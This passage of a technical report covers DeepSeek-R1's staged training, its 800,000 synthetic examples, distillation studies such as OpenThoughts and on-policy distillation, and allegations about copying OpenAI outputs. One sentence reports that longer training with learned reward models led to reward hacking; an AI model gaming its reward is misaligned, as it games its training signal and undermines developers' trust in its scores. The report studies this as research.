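| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests |

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, both rounds of fine-tuning started from V3-Base, so R1 contains none of the parameter changes that reinforcement learning made in R1-Zero or Dev2. R1 could learn from those models only through training on text they had written. Other developers soon adopted much the same sequence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo as examples.

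### The cold-start examples

DeepSeek calls its first set of examples "cold-start" data, because it gives reinforcement learning something to start from. The company made it as follows:

1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of varied reasoning problems several times each.
2. DeepSeek kept the attempts that had a correct final answer and a readable format. An algebra program compared mathematical expressions, and simple rules removed traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
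3. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style.
4. Using these as models, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the others. It also translated each trace into the language of the question and added a short written solution, with instructions not to add any new reasoning.
5. Annotators checked the results.

People shaped the synthetic data quite heavily, although a model wrote most of it. DeepSeek says its motive was mainly commercial. Users find a reasoning trace more engaging when it reads like one person's thoughts, but R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, so R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the company's engineering, not humanlike intelligence.

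Programming problems needed an extra step because the contest websites don't publish their test cases. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from one site and 2,504 from another, and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test inputs. It then ran solutions known to be correct and threw out any test they failed. From the remaining tests, it chose those that caught solutions known to be wrong. The verifier for these problems was therefore partly synthetic too.

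DeepSeek also had V3 write very short traces for sums such as 1 + 1, which keeps the model from reasoning at length about trivial questions.

The size of the cold-start set is uncertain. DeepSeek mentions only "thousands" of examples, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the number above 100,000. DeepSeek's figure seems safer, especially as the company attributes some of Dev1's weaknesses to the set's small size. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, noted that the set's exact composition was unknown. DeepSeek has since explained how it made the examples, but not how many there were of each kind.

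### Keeping the model to one language

Dev1 then went through reinforcement learning with nearly the same settings as R1-Zero. The main change was an additional reward for keeping to one language:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

DeepSeek simply added this to the other rewards. If a tenth of the words are in the wrong language, the trace loses 0.1, while a correct answer earns 1.

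DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more during training unless the reward was used. The reward kept its language consistent and left its performance in mathematics about the same, but made it slightly worse at programming. DeepSeek accepted this loss to make the output more readable.

### The 800,000 examples

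With Dev2, DeepSeek could produce examples on a large scale. It used rejection sampling to keep only correct responses to the reasoning prompts and also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 examples remained.

This time DeepSeek included some questions that fixed rules cannot grade. For these, it gave V3 the question, a reference answer and Dev2's response, and had V3 label the response correct or incorrect. This allows more kinds of question, but V3's grading mistakes can let bad examples into the data or remove good ones. DeepSeek found the method reliable for short, well-defined answers but much less suitable for long or open-ended ones.

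About 200,000 further examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Many come from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. For some of these tasks, V3 wrote a reasoning trace before the answer, but not for simple messages such as "hello". DeepSeek wanted these traces to have short paragraphs, a conversational tone and some thought about what the user needed, and annotators checked them for accuracy.

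The final set contains 804,745 examples and about 4.3 billion tokens:

| Type | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 | 36.4% |
| STEM | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 | 5.9% |

Mathematics and code make up about 75% of the examples in this dataset and, because their traces are long, 92% of the tokens. Science makes up less than 2% of the reasoning examples, although it had supplied over a quarter of the reasoning prompts for reinforcement learning.

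The data contains hardly any medicine. *DeepSeek-R1* does not break down the 10,124 STEM examples by subject, but if health and medicine had the same share as in the reinforcement learning prompts (at most 7.3%), no more than about 740 of them would be medical. The general examples may include some health questions too, but R1 clearly got little practice in reasoning about patients.

The data's composition also explains some of R1's weaknesses. Nearly all the examples are a single question and response, which DeepSeek says may limit R1 in longer conversations. The data is mostly in Chinese and English, and R1 sometimes reasons and replies in English when the user writes in a third language.

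DeepSeek spent $10,000 on computing for its fine-tuning data, or a little over one cent per example. That doesn't include the annotators' pay or the cost of training the models that wrote the text.

DeepSeek had earlier tried to produce solutions with Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate method that the Go program AlphaGo had made famous. The model broke each answer into steps, a second network estimated which partial answers were promising, and the search explored those further. DeepSeek then trained both networks on the solutions it found. But there are far more ways to continue a text than there are moves in chess, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train well enough to guide the search. The simpler method of sampling complete answers and discarding the wrong ones worked.

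### The final stage

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the 800,000 examples to produce Dev3, then trained Dev3 for 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. It still used fixed rules to assign rewards on reasoning problems. For general requests, DeepSeek used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. V3 compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept the pairs where one response was clearly better. The reward model therefore learned from V3's preferences rather than directly from people's. It scored only the final response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model's score also covered the reasoning trace.

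DeepSeek used general requests and these learned rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

### What each stage gained and lost

DeepSeek tested all five models on the same benchmarks, and the table includes two that this report has not yet introduced. Aider-Polyglot tests practical programming in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge responses to open-ended requests.

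| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

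Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Dev1 was trained from V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero, so the lower score does not show that the cold-start data damaged an existing ability, although DeepSeek describes it as a partial degradation. V3-Base solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, and fine-tuning it on thousands of edited traces raised that to 59.0%. This was about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. It is a large gain for so little data, but producing the traces depended on R1-Zero having first gone through that reinforcement learning.

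Reinforcement learning then raised Dev2's AIME score to 74.0, but its IFEval score rose by only 0.3 points. Training on reasoning problems evidently did little to improve instruction following. R1-Zero had scored 12 points lower on IFEval than V3-Base.

Dev3 had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it did slightly better on AIME than Dev2, the model that wrote its reasoning examples. Filtering probably helped, since Dev3 learned only from Dev2's correct and readable responses. The general and software engineering examples also seem to have helped, as scores rose by 19 points on Aider-Polyglot and 6 on IFEval. The only score in the table that fell at this stage was SimpleQA, by 3.3 points.

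The last stage mostly improved responses to general requests, with a gain of 25.5 points on AlpacaEval. This is weaker evidence than human judgement would be, because a language model scores AlpacaEval and R1 was trained partly to score well with another language model. Some human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for style. DeepSeek calls the last stage's gains in mathematics and code marginal, but R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,746 to 2,029.

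R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, at 71.5 against 75.8, a gap of eight or nine of the 198 questions. The gap was larger on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, at 78.8 against 88.1. The shortage of science in the 800,000 examples can't be the whole explanation, because Dev1 and Dev2 were already behind before DeepSeek used that set. Another possible cause is that R1 had less reinforcement learning, about 80 hours against R1-Zero's 198 on the same number of chips. The language reward or the more human style of reasoning may also have lowered its scores. DeepSeek acknowledges that human ways of thinking may limit the potential of R1-Zero's raw traces, but it tested the language reward only on mathematics and programming.

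### The six distilled models

DeepSeek next used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from other companies. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Each went through the data two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from OpenAI, is included for comparison:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
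| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (not distilled) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek calls all six starting models base models, but the two smallest had already been trained to specialise in mathematics, and the largest had been trained to follow instructions. These differences make it hard to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its earlier training.

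The smallest model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. DeepSeek finds it notable that a model this small could outperform the best closed models, but it did so only in mathematics. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give 25%, and solved about half as many programming problems as GPT-4o. Long traces seem to help a small model much more with competition mathematics than with questions that also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

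DeepSeek reports that the distilled models beat the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. However, its main comparison is with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how much distillation raised each starting model's scores.

### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

A smaller model might have done just as well with R1-Zero's training method and no teacher. DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, running more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems:

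| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test. It probably also took far less computation, because the student model trained on about 800,000 existing examples two or three times, while reinforcement learning at DeepSeek's usual settings required generating and scoring more than five million outputs.

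The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of training the teacher, a model about 20 times the student's size. The result is therefore useful to anyone who can use an existing reasoning model, but it doesn't show how to build the first one. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

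DeepSeek also did not apply reinforcement learning to the small models after distillation. It expected that doing so would improve them substantially, but left this for others to try.

In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME through reinforcement learning alone. Their outputs grew longer but were repetitive. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only in models with 32 billion parameters or more.

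### Did DeepSeek use OpenAI's outputs?

Soon after R1's release, media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning traces of its o1 model, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that o1's visible step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival, and that OpenAI would find this difficult to prove.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The company accepts that text from OpenAI's models reached the base model indirectly, through web pages containing a significant number of their answers. But *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately include text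 generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining.

DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, and OpenAI released the first version of o1 that September. If the cutoff is right, the web pages V3-Base was trained on contained answers from ordinary chat models, not from o1.

In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that reinforcement learning worked because V3-Base was already good at guessing. If the right answer is among the model's 15 most probable ones, training can move it to the top. Answers from OpenAI's models may have helped V3-Base reach that level.

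In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much stronger accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They state that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, in order to train R1 and V3. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies add that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of this data.

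This is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek told the referees, at least if the campaigns collected reasoning examples from OpenAI. The agencies may well have evidence they can't publish, but their summary doesn't identify which stage of R1's training used the material. One place to look is the general examples, since many came from V3's fine-tuning data.

DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check its account. *DeepSeek-R1* announces the data's public release but has "xxx" where the address should be.

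Most of the other accusations concern later models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to train R1's successor (Taipei Times, 2026). Toner (2026) told the Senate about an Anthropic report that accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts for the same purpose. By October, there were reports that DeepSeek had trained newer models on outputs from GPT-6 Astra (International Business Times UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, 2026). China's embassy rejected a similar White House accusation as "pure slander" (PC Gamer). These claims make it more plausible that DeepSeek did something similar in 2024, but they aren't evidence about R1.

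DeepSeek's best evidence that its method doesn't depend on copied reasoning is an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025 the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the reasoning of a model that could not have been trained on o1's output. But its AIME 2024 score remained far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the experiment can't show what went into R1's fine-tuning data.

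## What makes synthetic reasoning data effective?

DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach much smaller models to reason, but did not test which features of the examples mattered. Anyone building such a dataset has to decide where to get questions, how hard they should be, which model should answer them, how many times it should answer each one, and whether to discard wrong answers. The OpenThoughts project tested these decisions in over 1,000 controlled experiments.

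Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, looked into whether people had already written suitable reasoning traces. They trained a classifier to recognise text like R1's traces and used it to search a large collection of web pages, but even the closest matches, such as an answer page for a school algebra textbook, looked nothing like R1's traces.

### How OpenThoughts tested its choices

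For each experiment, Guha and colleagues built a dataset of 31,600 examples, changing one choice in how it was made. They fine-tuned the same student model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each dataset and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. R1 wrote the answers except in experiments that compared teachers. The answers cost about $300 per dataset, so the team could afford to repeat the procedure many times.

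They settled the choices one after another, keeping the best option, or one almost as good that could produce more data:

| Choice | Options | Effect on the average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of questions | 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics, 14 for science | 17.2 points between the best and worst code sources |
| Number of sources | The best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | For code, 41.3 with two sources and 36.4 with sixteen |
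| Question filter | Difficulty, length of a model's answer, older text classifiers | About 4 to 6 points better than random selection |
| Answers per question | 1, 4 or 16 | Little difference at equal dataset size |
| Answer filter | Checking by a model, length, language and others | No significant gain |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B ahead of R1 by 1.9 points for code and 2.6 for mathematics |

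The choices were made one at a time, so most combinations were not tested. For example, the question filter that works best with R1's traces may not work best with traces from another teacher model.

### Which questions to use

The source of the questions had a large effect, even though R1 answered all of them and every dataset was the same size. The best code sources were a forum where people compete to write the shortest program and a collection of programming contest problems. On the mathematics tests, training on a set of model-written questions gave an average score of 58.8, and training on a set of human-written ones gave 58.5, so it doesn't seem to matter much whether a person or a model wrote the question.

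Adding more sources of questions lowered the scores, but Guha and colleagues added the best ones first, so each new source was worse than those already in the mix. The experiment shows that the quality of the questions matters more than their variety, but it does not show that variety is harmful.

Two ways of picking questions worked best. One was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated most difficult. The other was to have a model answer every question and keep those with the longest answers. Both favour questions that need a lot of reasoning.

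The traces also needed to be long. Starting from 12,000 examples, Guha and colleagues dropped every trace longer than 8,192 tokens, and the student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 42.3. A 2,048-token limit lowered it to 34.2, though both limits also left fewer examples. When they instead removed the model's self-reflection ("wait", "but wait") from the traces, the score fell to 26.3. They take this as evidence that self-reflection is essential, but the edit shortened the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to about 300, so it must have removed most of the other reasoning too.

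However, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that some researchers find accuracy rises with trace length and then falls, with the best length greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. A long trace is also no sign of a correct answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 18,198 tokens on the AIME 2024 problems it got wrong, compared with 7,817 on those it got right.

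Test questions can end up in any of these sources. Guha and colleagues removed examples that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test question or closely resembled one character by character. When they tried this filter on 3,092 planted test questions, many of them reworded, it missed 12. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to check the finished model for contamination. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that a distilled model writes with unusual certainty when it answers a question from its training set. Given one question from the training set and one from outside it, the paper's method could tell them apart about 92% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter student.

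### How many answers per question

With the dataset fixed at 31,600 examples, 16 answers per question leaves room for only about 2,000 different questions. Using so few questions had surprisingly little effect. In the science experiments, every combination of answer count and duplicate removal gave an average score between 34.2 and 36.2. In mathematics, four answers per question worked best, followed by sixteen.

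Good questions are scarce, and asking the teacher model each one 16 times produces 16 times as many examples. This doesn't improve a dataset of a given size, but it allows a larger one. Scores rose as datasets grew from 316 to 31,600 examples and, on many tests, kept rising up to about a million.

### Why wrong answers can still teach

To test answer filters, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and kept half with each filter. For mathematics, student models averaged 41.6 when trained on a random half, 40.0 when trained on answers that a GPT model had judged correct, and 41.9 when trained on all 63,200. The final OpenThoughts dataset therefore includes wrong answers.

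A trace with a wrong answer can still be useful for training because fine-tuning gives every token equal weight. In a trace of 6,000 tokens, the final answer takes up only a handful, and a solution that goes wrong near the end may contain thousands of tokens of sensible planning, calculation and checking before that. Filtering out wrong answers also removes the most examples from the hardest questions, which are the most useful ones, and checkers make mistakes. When Guha and colleagues checked an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples with a stricter program, only 83,000 remained, and the student model's score on MATH-500 fell from 89.0 to 82.2. The loss of data may explain part of that drop.

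Yu and colleagues describe other studies that support the same conclusion. In one, disrupting the order and structure of the steps did more damage than corrupting their content. In another, model-written traces, even those with errors, worked better than human-written ones, perhaps because they were closer to how the student model already wrote. In an extreme case, training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. That is hard to explain unless the model could already reason and mostly learned to write at length before answering.

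Filtering sometimes helps. On the earlier OpenThoughts dataset, checking answers lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5. One possible reason is that a weak student can learn from nearly any trace R1 writes, while a stronger student gains less from R1's failures.

Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. They had R1 label 2,000 opinions five times each and kept the responses that agreed with the majority label for each opinion as training data. The smaller model was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 73.9% for R1. Filtering with expert labels instead raised its accuracy only to 82.8%, so a majority vote may be an inexpensive substitute for expert labels. But every version of the experiment used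 some filter, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering.

### Choosing a teacher

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scores slightly higher on average across twelve tests (65.3 against 64.2). R1 is far ahead on the science tests, but QwQ-32B is ahead on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The result shows that a model's test scores are an unreliable guide to its value as a teacher, but it does not show that weaker models teach better.

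Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus did badly for a more trivial reason. It often omits the markers that show where its program code begins, and the scoring software then marks the code wrong. A student model trained on its answers to code questions scored 0.5% on the programming tests, presumably because it had learned to omit the markers too.

The choice of teacher model affects a student's performance even when the questions are the same. Guha and colleagues compared reasoning traces written by three models for s1K, a set of 1,000 questions. On GPQA Diamond, students scored 63.6% when trained on traces from R1, 59.6% when trained on traces from Google's Gemini, and 51.5% when trained on traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

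Later work examines how a teacher reasons. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that teachers whose traces move steadily towards an answer can be more effective than those whose traces branch in many directions. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compared two teachers that run code while they reason. A 4-billion-parameter student became more accurate and wrote shorter responses when it learned from the teacher that made frequent, simple calls.

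Comparing candidate teacher models by training a student on a sample from each is slow. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) presents a method for choosing a teacher before generating the full dataset. For a set of 1,000 medical examples, the method selected QwQ-32B from among the smaller models its developers could run.

Synthetic data can also come from several teachers. *MMVistaReason* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used three to answer questions about images, after discarding every question that a 4-billion-parameter model could solve in any of four attempts. The remaining questions went first to a 9-billion-parameter teacher, then to a 27-billion-parameter one if that failed, and finally to one with 122 billion parameters. About two-thirds of the 528,000 final examples came from the smallest teacher, which limited the use of the most expensive one.

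### OpenThinker3-7B against DeepSeek's distilled model

Guha and colleagues scaled their best recipe up to 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. They called the resulting model OpenThinker3-7B. Their main comparison is with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on its 800,000 examples:

| Benchmark | OpenThinker3-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
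| AIME 2024 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 51.7 | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| Average of 12 tests | 55.3 | 42.9 |

The GPQA gap is probably about 5 points, not 20.5. Elsewhere in the same paper, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averages 48.8% over 43 runs, close to the 49.1% that DeepSeek reported.

The two models also had different starting points, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data. OpenThinker3-7B began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model trained to follow instructions, and DeepSeek's began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. A fairer test is to train the same model on different datasets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also did better when trained on OpenThoughts3 than on several other public datasets, both large and small.

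All of these scores come from models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Many developers add reinforcement learning afterwards, and Yu and colleagues warn that the model that scores best after fine-tuning is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

### A thousand examples or a million?

In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 and Ye and colleagues' LIMO each reported large improvements in reasoning using only about 1,000 carefully chosen, difficult questions. These results seem to contradict the case for scale. Yu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that the quality and structure of the examples matter more than their number.

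The size of the student model explains much of the difference. The best-known s1 and LIMO models have 32 billion parameters, while OpenThoughts mostly trained models with 7 billion. A large base model has already been trained on a lot of mathematics and can often do the individual steps, so a few examples may be enough to make it use them in a long trace. DeepSeek's small cold-start set had a similarly large effect on V3-Base, which is even bigger. Smaller students seem to need more examples. Lin and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter student did as well with a moderately difficult subset of 124,000 examples as with all 528,000, while their 4-billion-parameter student benefited from the wider set.

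The two sides also measure success differently. s1 and LIMO compare the trained model with the same model before training, and by that measure the first thousand examples make a large difference. OpenThoughts aimed for the highest score a small model could reach. Its successive 7-billion-parameter models scored 14.3% on AIME 2024 with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The recipe also improved between models, so dataset size doesn't explain the whole gain, but in the OpenThoughts comparisons no set of 1,000 examples brought a 7-billion-parameter model close to that level.

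### Training a model on its own answers

A model can also serve as its own teacher. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took questions from OpenThoughts, ignored the answers, and used Alibaba's Qwen3 models as follows:

1. The model writes up to eight solutions to each question.
2. The same model judges each solution for factual accuracy, correctness, and whether it fits the original question, up to five times for each check.
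3. The researchers keep a solution only if it passes every time.
4. They fine-tune the model on the solutions that remain.

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT, another high-school mathematics contest. The headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics appears to be the sum of these two. The model also improved in science and programming, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved less and less consistently across these tests.

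Filtering was necessary in this setting. When Lee and Liang trained the model on its own unfiltered solutions to programming problems, it got worse. This doesn't really conflict with the OpenThoughts result, because a stronger teacher's wrong answers can still contain better reasoning than the student would produce, while a model's own unfiltered answers mostly repeat what it already does, including its mistakes.

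Lee and Liang's procedure runs only once. Repeating it could gradually narrow what a model writes, because each round keeps the solutions that the model tends to both produce and approve. The nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own output. Yue and colleagues measured a fall in pass@k there, which is a narrowing of this kind. They found no such loss in a model distilled from R1, which suggests that text from a different model helps.

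Restarting fine-tuning from the original model in each round, as in STaR and R1, may also limit the damage, although the training text still comes from models fine-tuned in earlier rounds.

### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because it trains only on situations the teacher got into. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher score text that the student writes. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, give the quantity that training minimises as

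$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the student's response of $T$ tokens, and $h_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far. $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_\phi$ is the teacher. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, summed over all possible next tokens $v$. It is zero if they agree exactly.

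Suppose only two tokens could come next, a plus sign and a minus sign. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.4)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.6)\approx0.33$. Many developers use an estimate that needs less computation. It scores only the token the student wrote, using the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. A plus sign then scores $\ln(0.4/0.8)\approx-0.69$ and becomes less likely, while a minus sign scores $\ln(0.6/0.2)\approx+1.10$ and becomes more likely.

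The method gives each token its own score, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same one. It doesn't need a verifier, but it needs the teacher's token probabilities, so it won't work with a closed model that returns only text.

The teacher model doesn't have to know the final answer, since nobody checks it. Li and colleagues trained some students on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, and others on 25,000 that it had never solved. Both groups reached nearly the same accuracy. They conclude that the student learns how the teacher reasons, not its answers to particular problems.

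Their results across subjects support this. The students were small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and some of the teachers were the same models after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. The students approached these teachers' level in mathematics even when they practised only on code or science prompts, and prompts about following instructions also helped. Mathematics prompts improved the students' programming too. Habits such as checking a step appear in responses on any subject, which may be why correcting them in one subject changes them in others.

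Weaknesses can transfer from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher was strong in mathematics but worse than its student in science, and training with it lowered the student's score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, even when all the prompts were mathematical.

Teacher and student also need a common origin for this to work well. A 7-billion-parameter student learned much more from a teacher built on the same base model than from a stronger 14-billion-parameter teacher built on a different one. When the teacher had a different origin, the student improved mostly in the subject of the prompts. A shared origin might help explain the OpenThoughts result, since QwQ-32B and the student it taught are both Alibaba models, though the two teachers also differ in other ways.

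### DeepSeek's training after R1

DeepSeek has since made on-policy distillation a central part of its own training. R1 and the later V3.2 both had a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed kinds of prompts. For DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, the company replaced this stage entirely with on-policy distillation (DeepSeek, 2026).

For V4, DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, programming, following instructions, or working as an agent with tools. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, with settings close to those of earlier models. A single student model then learns from more than ten of these specialists by on-policy distillation. The training loss is a weighted sum of the student's divergences from these teachers.

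DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because it found that the estimate that requires less computation often made training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that information about alternative tokens may matter more when a student has many teachers.

For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek now has the model in training grade responses against written criteria, rather than using separate reward models as it did for R1. DeepSeek trains the model's judging and answering together, and says this needs few human annotations.

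DeepSeek reports that merging specialists this way largely avoids the drops in performance that mixed reinforcement learning often causes. Lin and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale when they combined two specialists in visual reasoning. The average score over 15 tests rose from 70.8 to 72.8 for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 72.3 to 74.4 for a 9-billion-parameter one, while mixed reinforcement learning made the models worse on some tests.

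Li and colleagues, however, found that sending each prompt to the right specialist did not confine that specialist's influence to its own subject. When they changed the proportions of the prompts, the student improved in one area and got worse in another. DeepSeek may have avoided much of this problem, because Li and colleagues used far smaller students than V4 and the estimate of the divergence that requires less computation. Even so, a developer who adds a specialist in one subject should test the combined model on all the other subjects.

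## Do gains from mathematics and code carry over to other subjects?

Most problems whose answers a program can check come from mathematics and programming, so it matters whether training on them also improves a model in other subjects, an effect researchers call transfer. In 2025, Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task and summed up the results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models kept getting worse at versions of the tasks not covered in training.

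Later studies support part of this slogan. Reinforcement learning usually harms performance in other subjects less than supervised fine-tuning does, but its gains there are small and uneven, and some come from learning to answer in the format a test expects.

### One set of problems, two training methods

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, and the same roughly 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding only correct final answers. They fine-tuned another copy on reasoning traces written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces that reached the right answer. Both copies went through the problems about one and a half times.

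The tests fall into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning, and "non-reasoning" tasks that need little working out.

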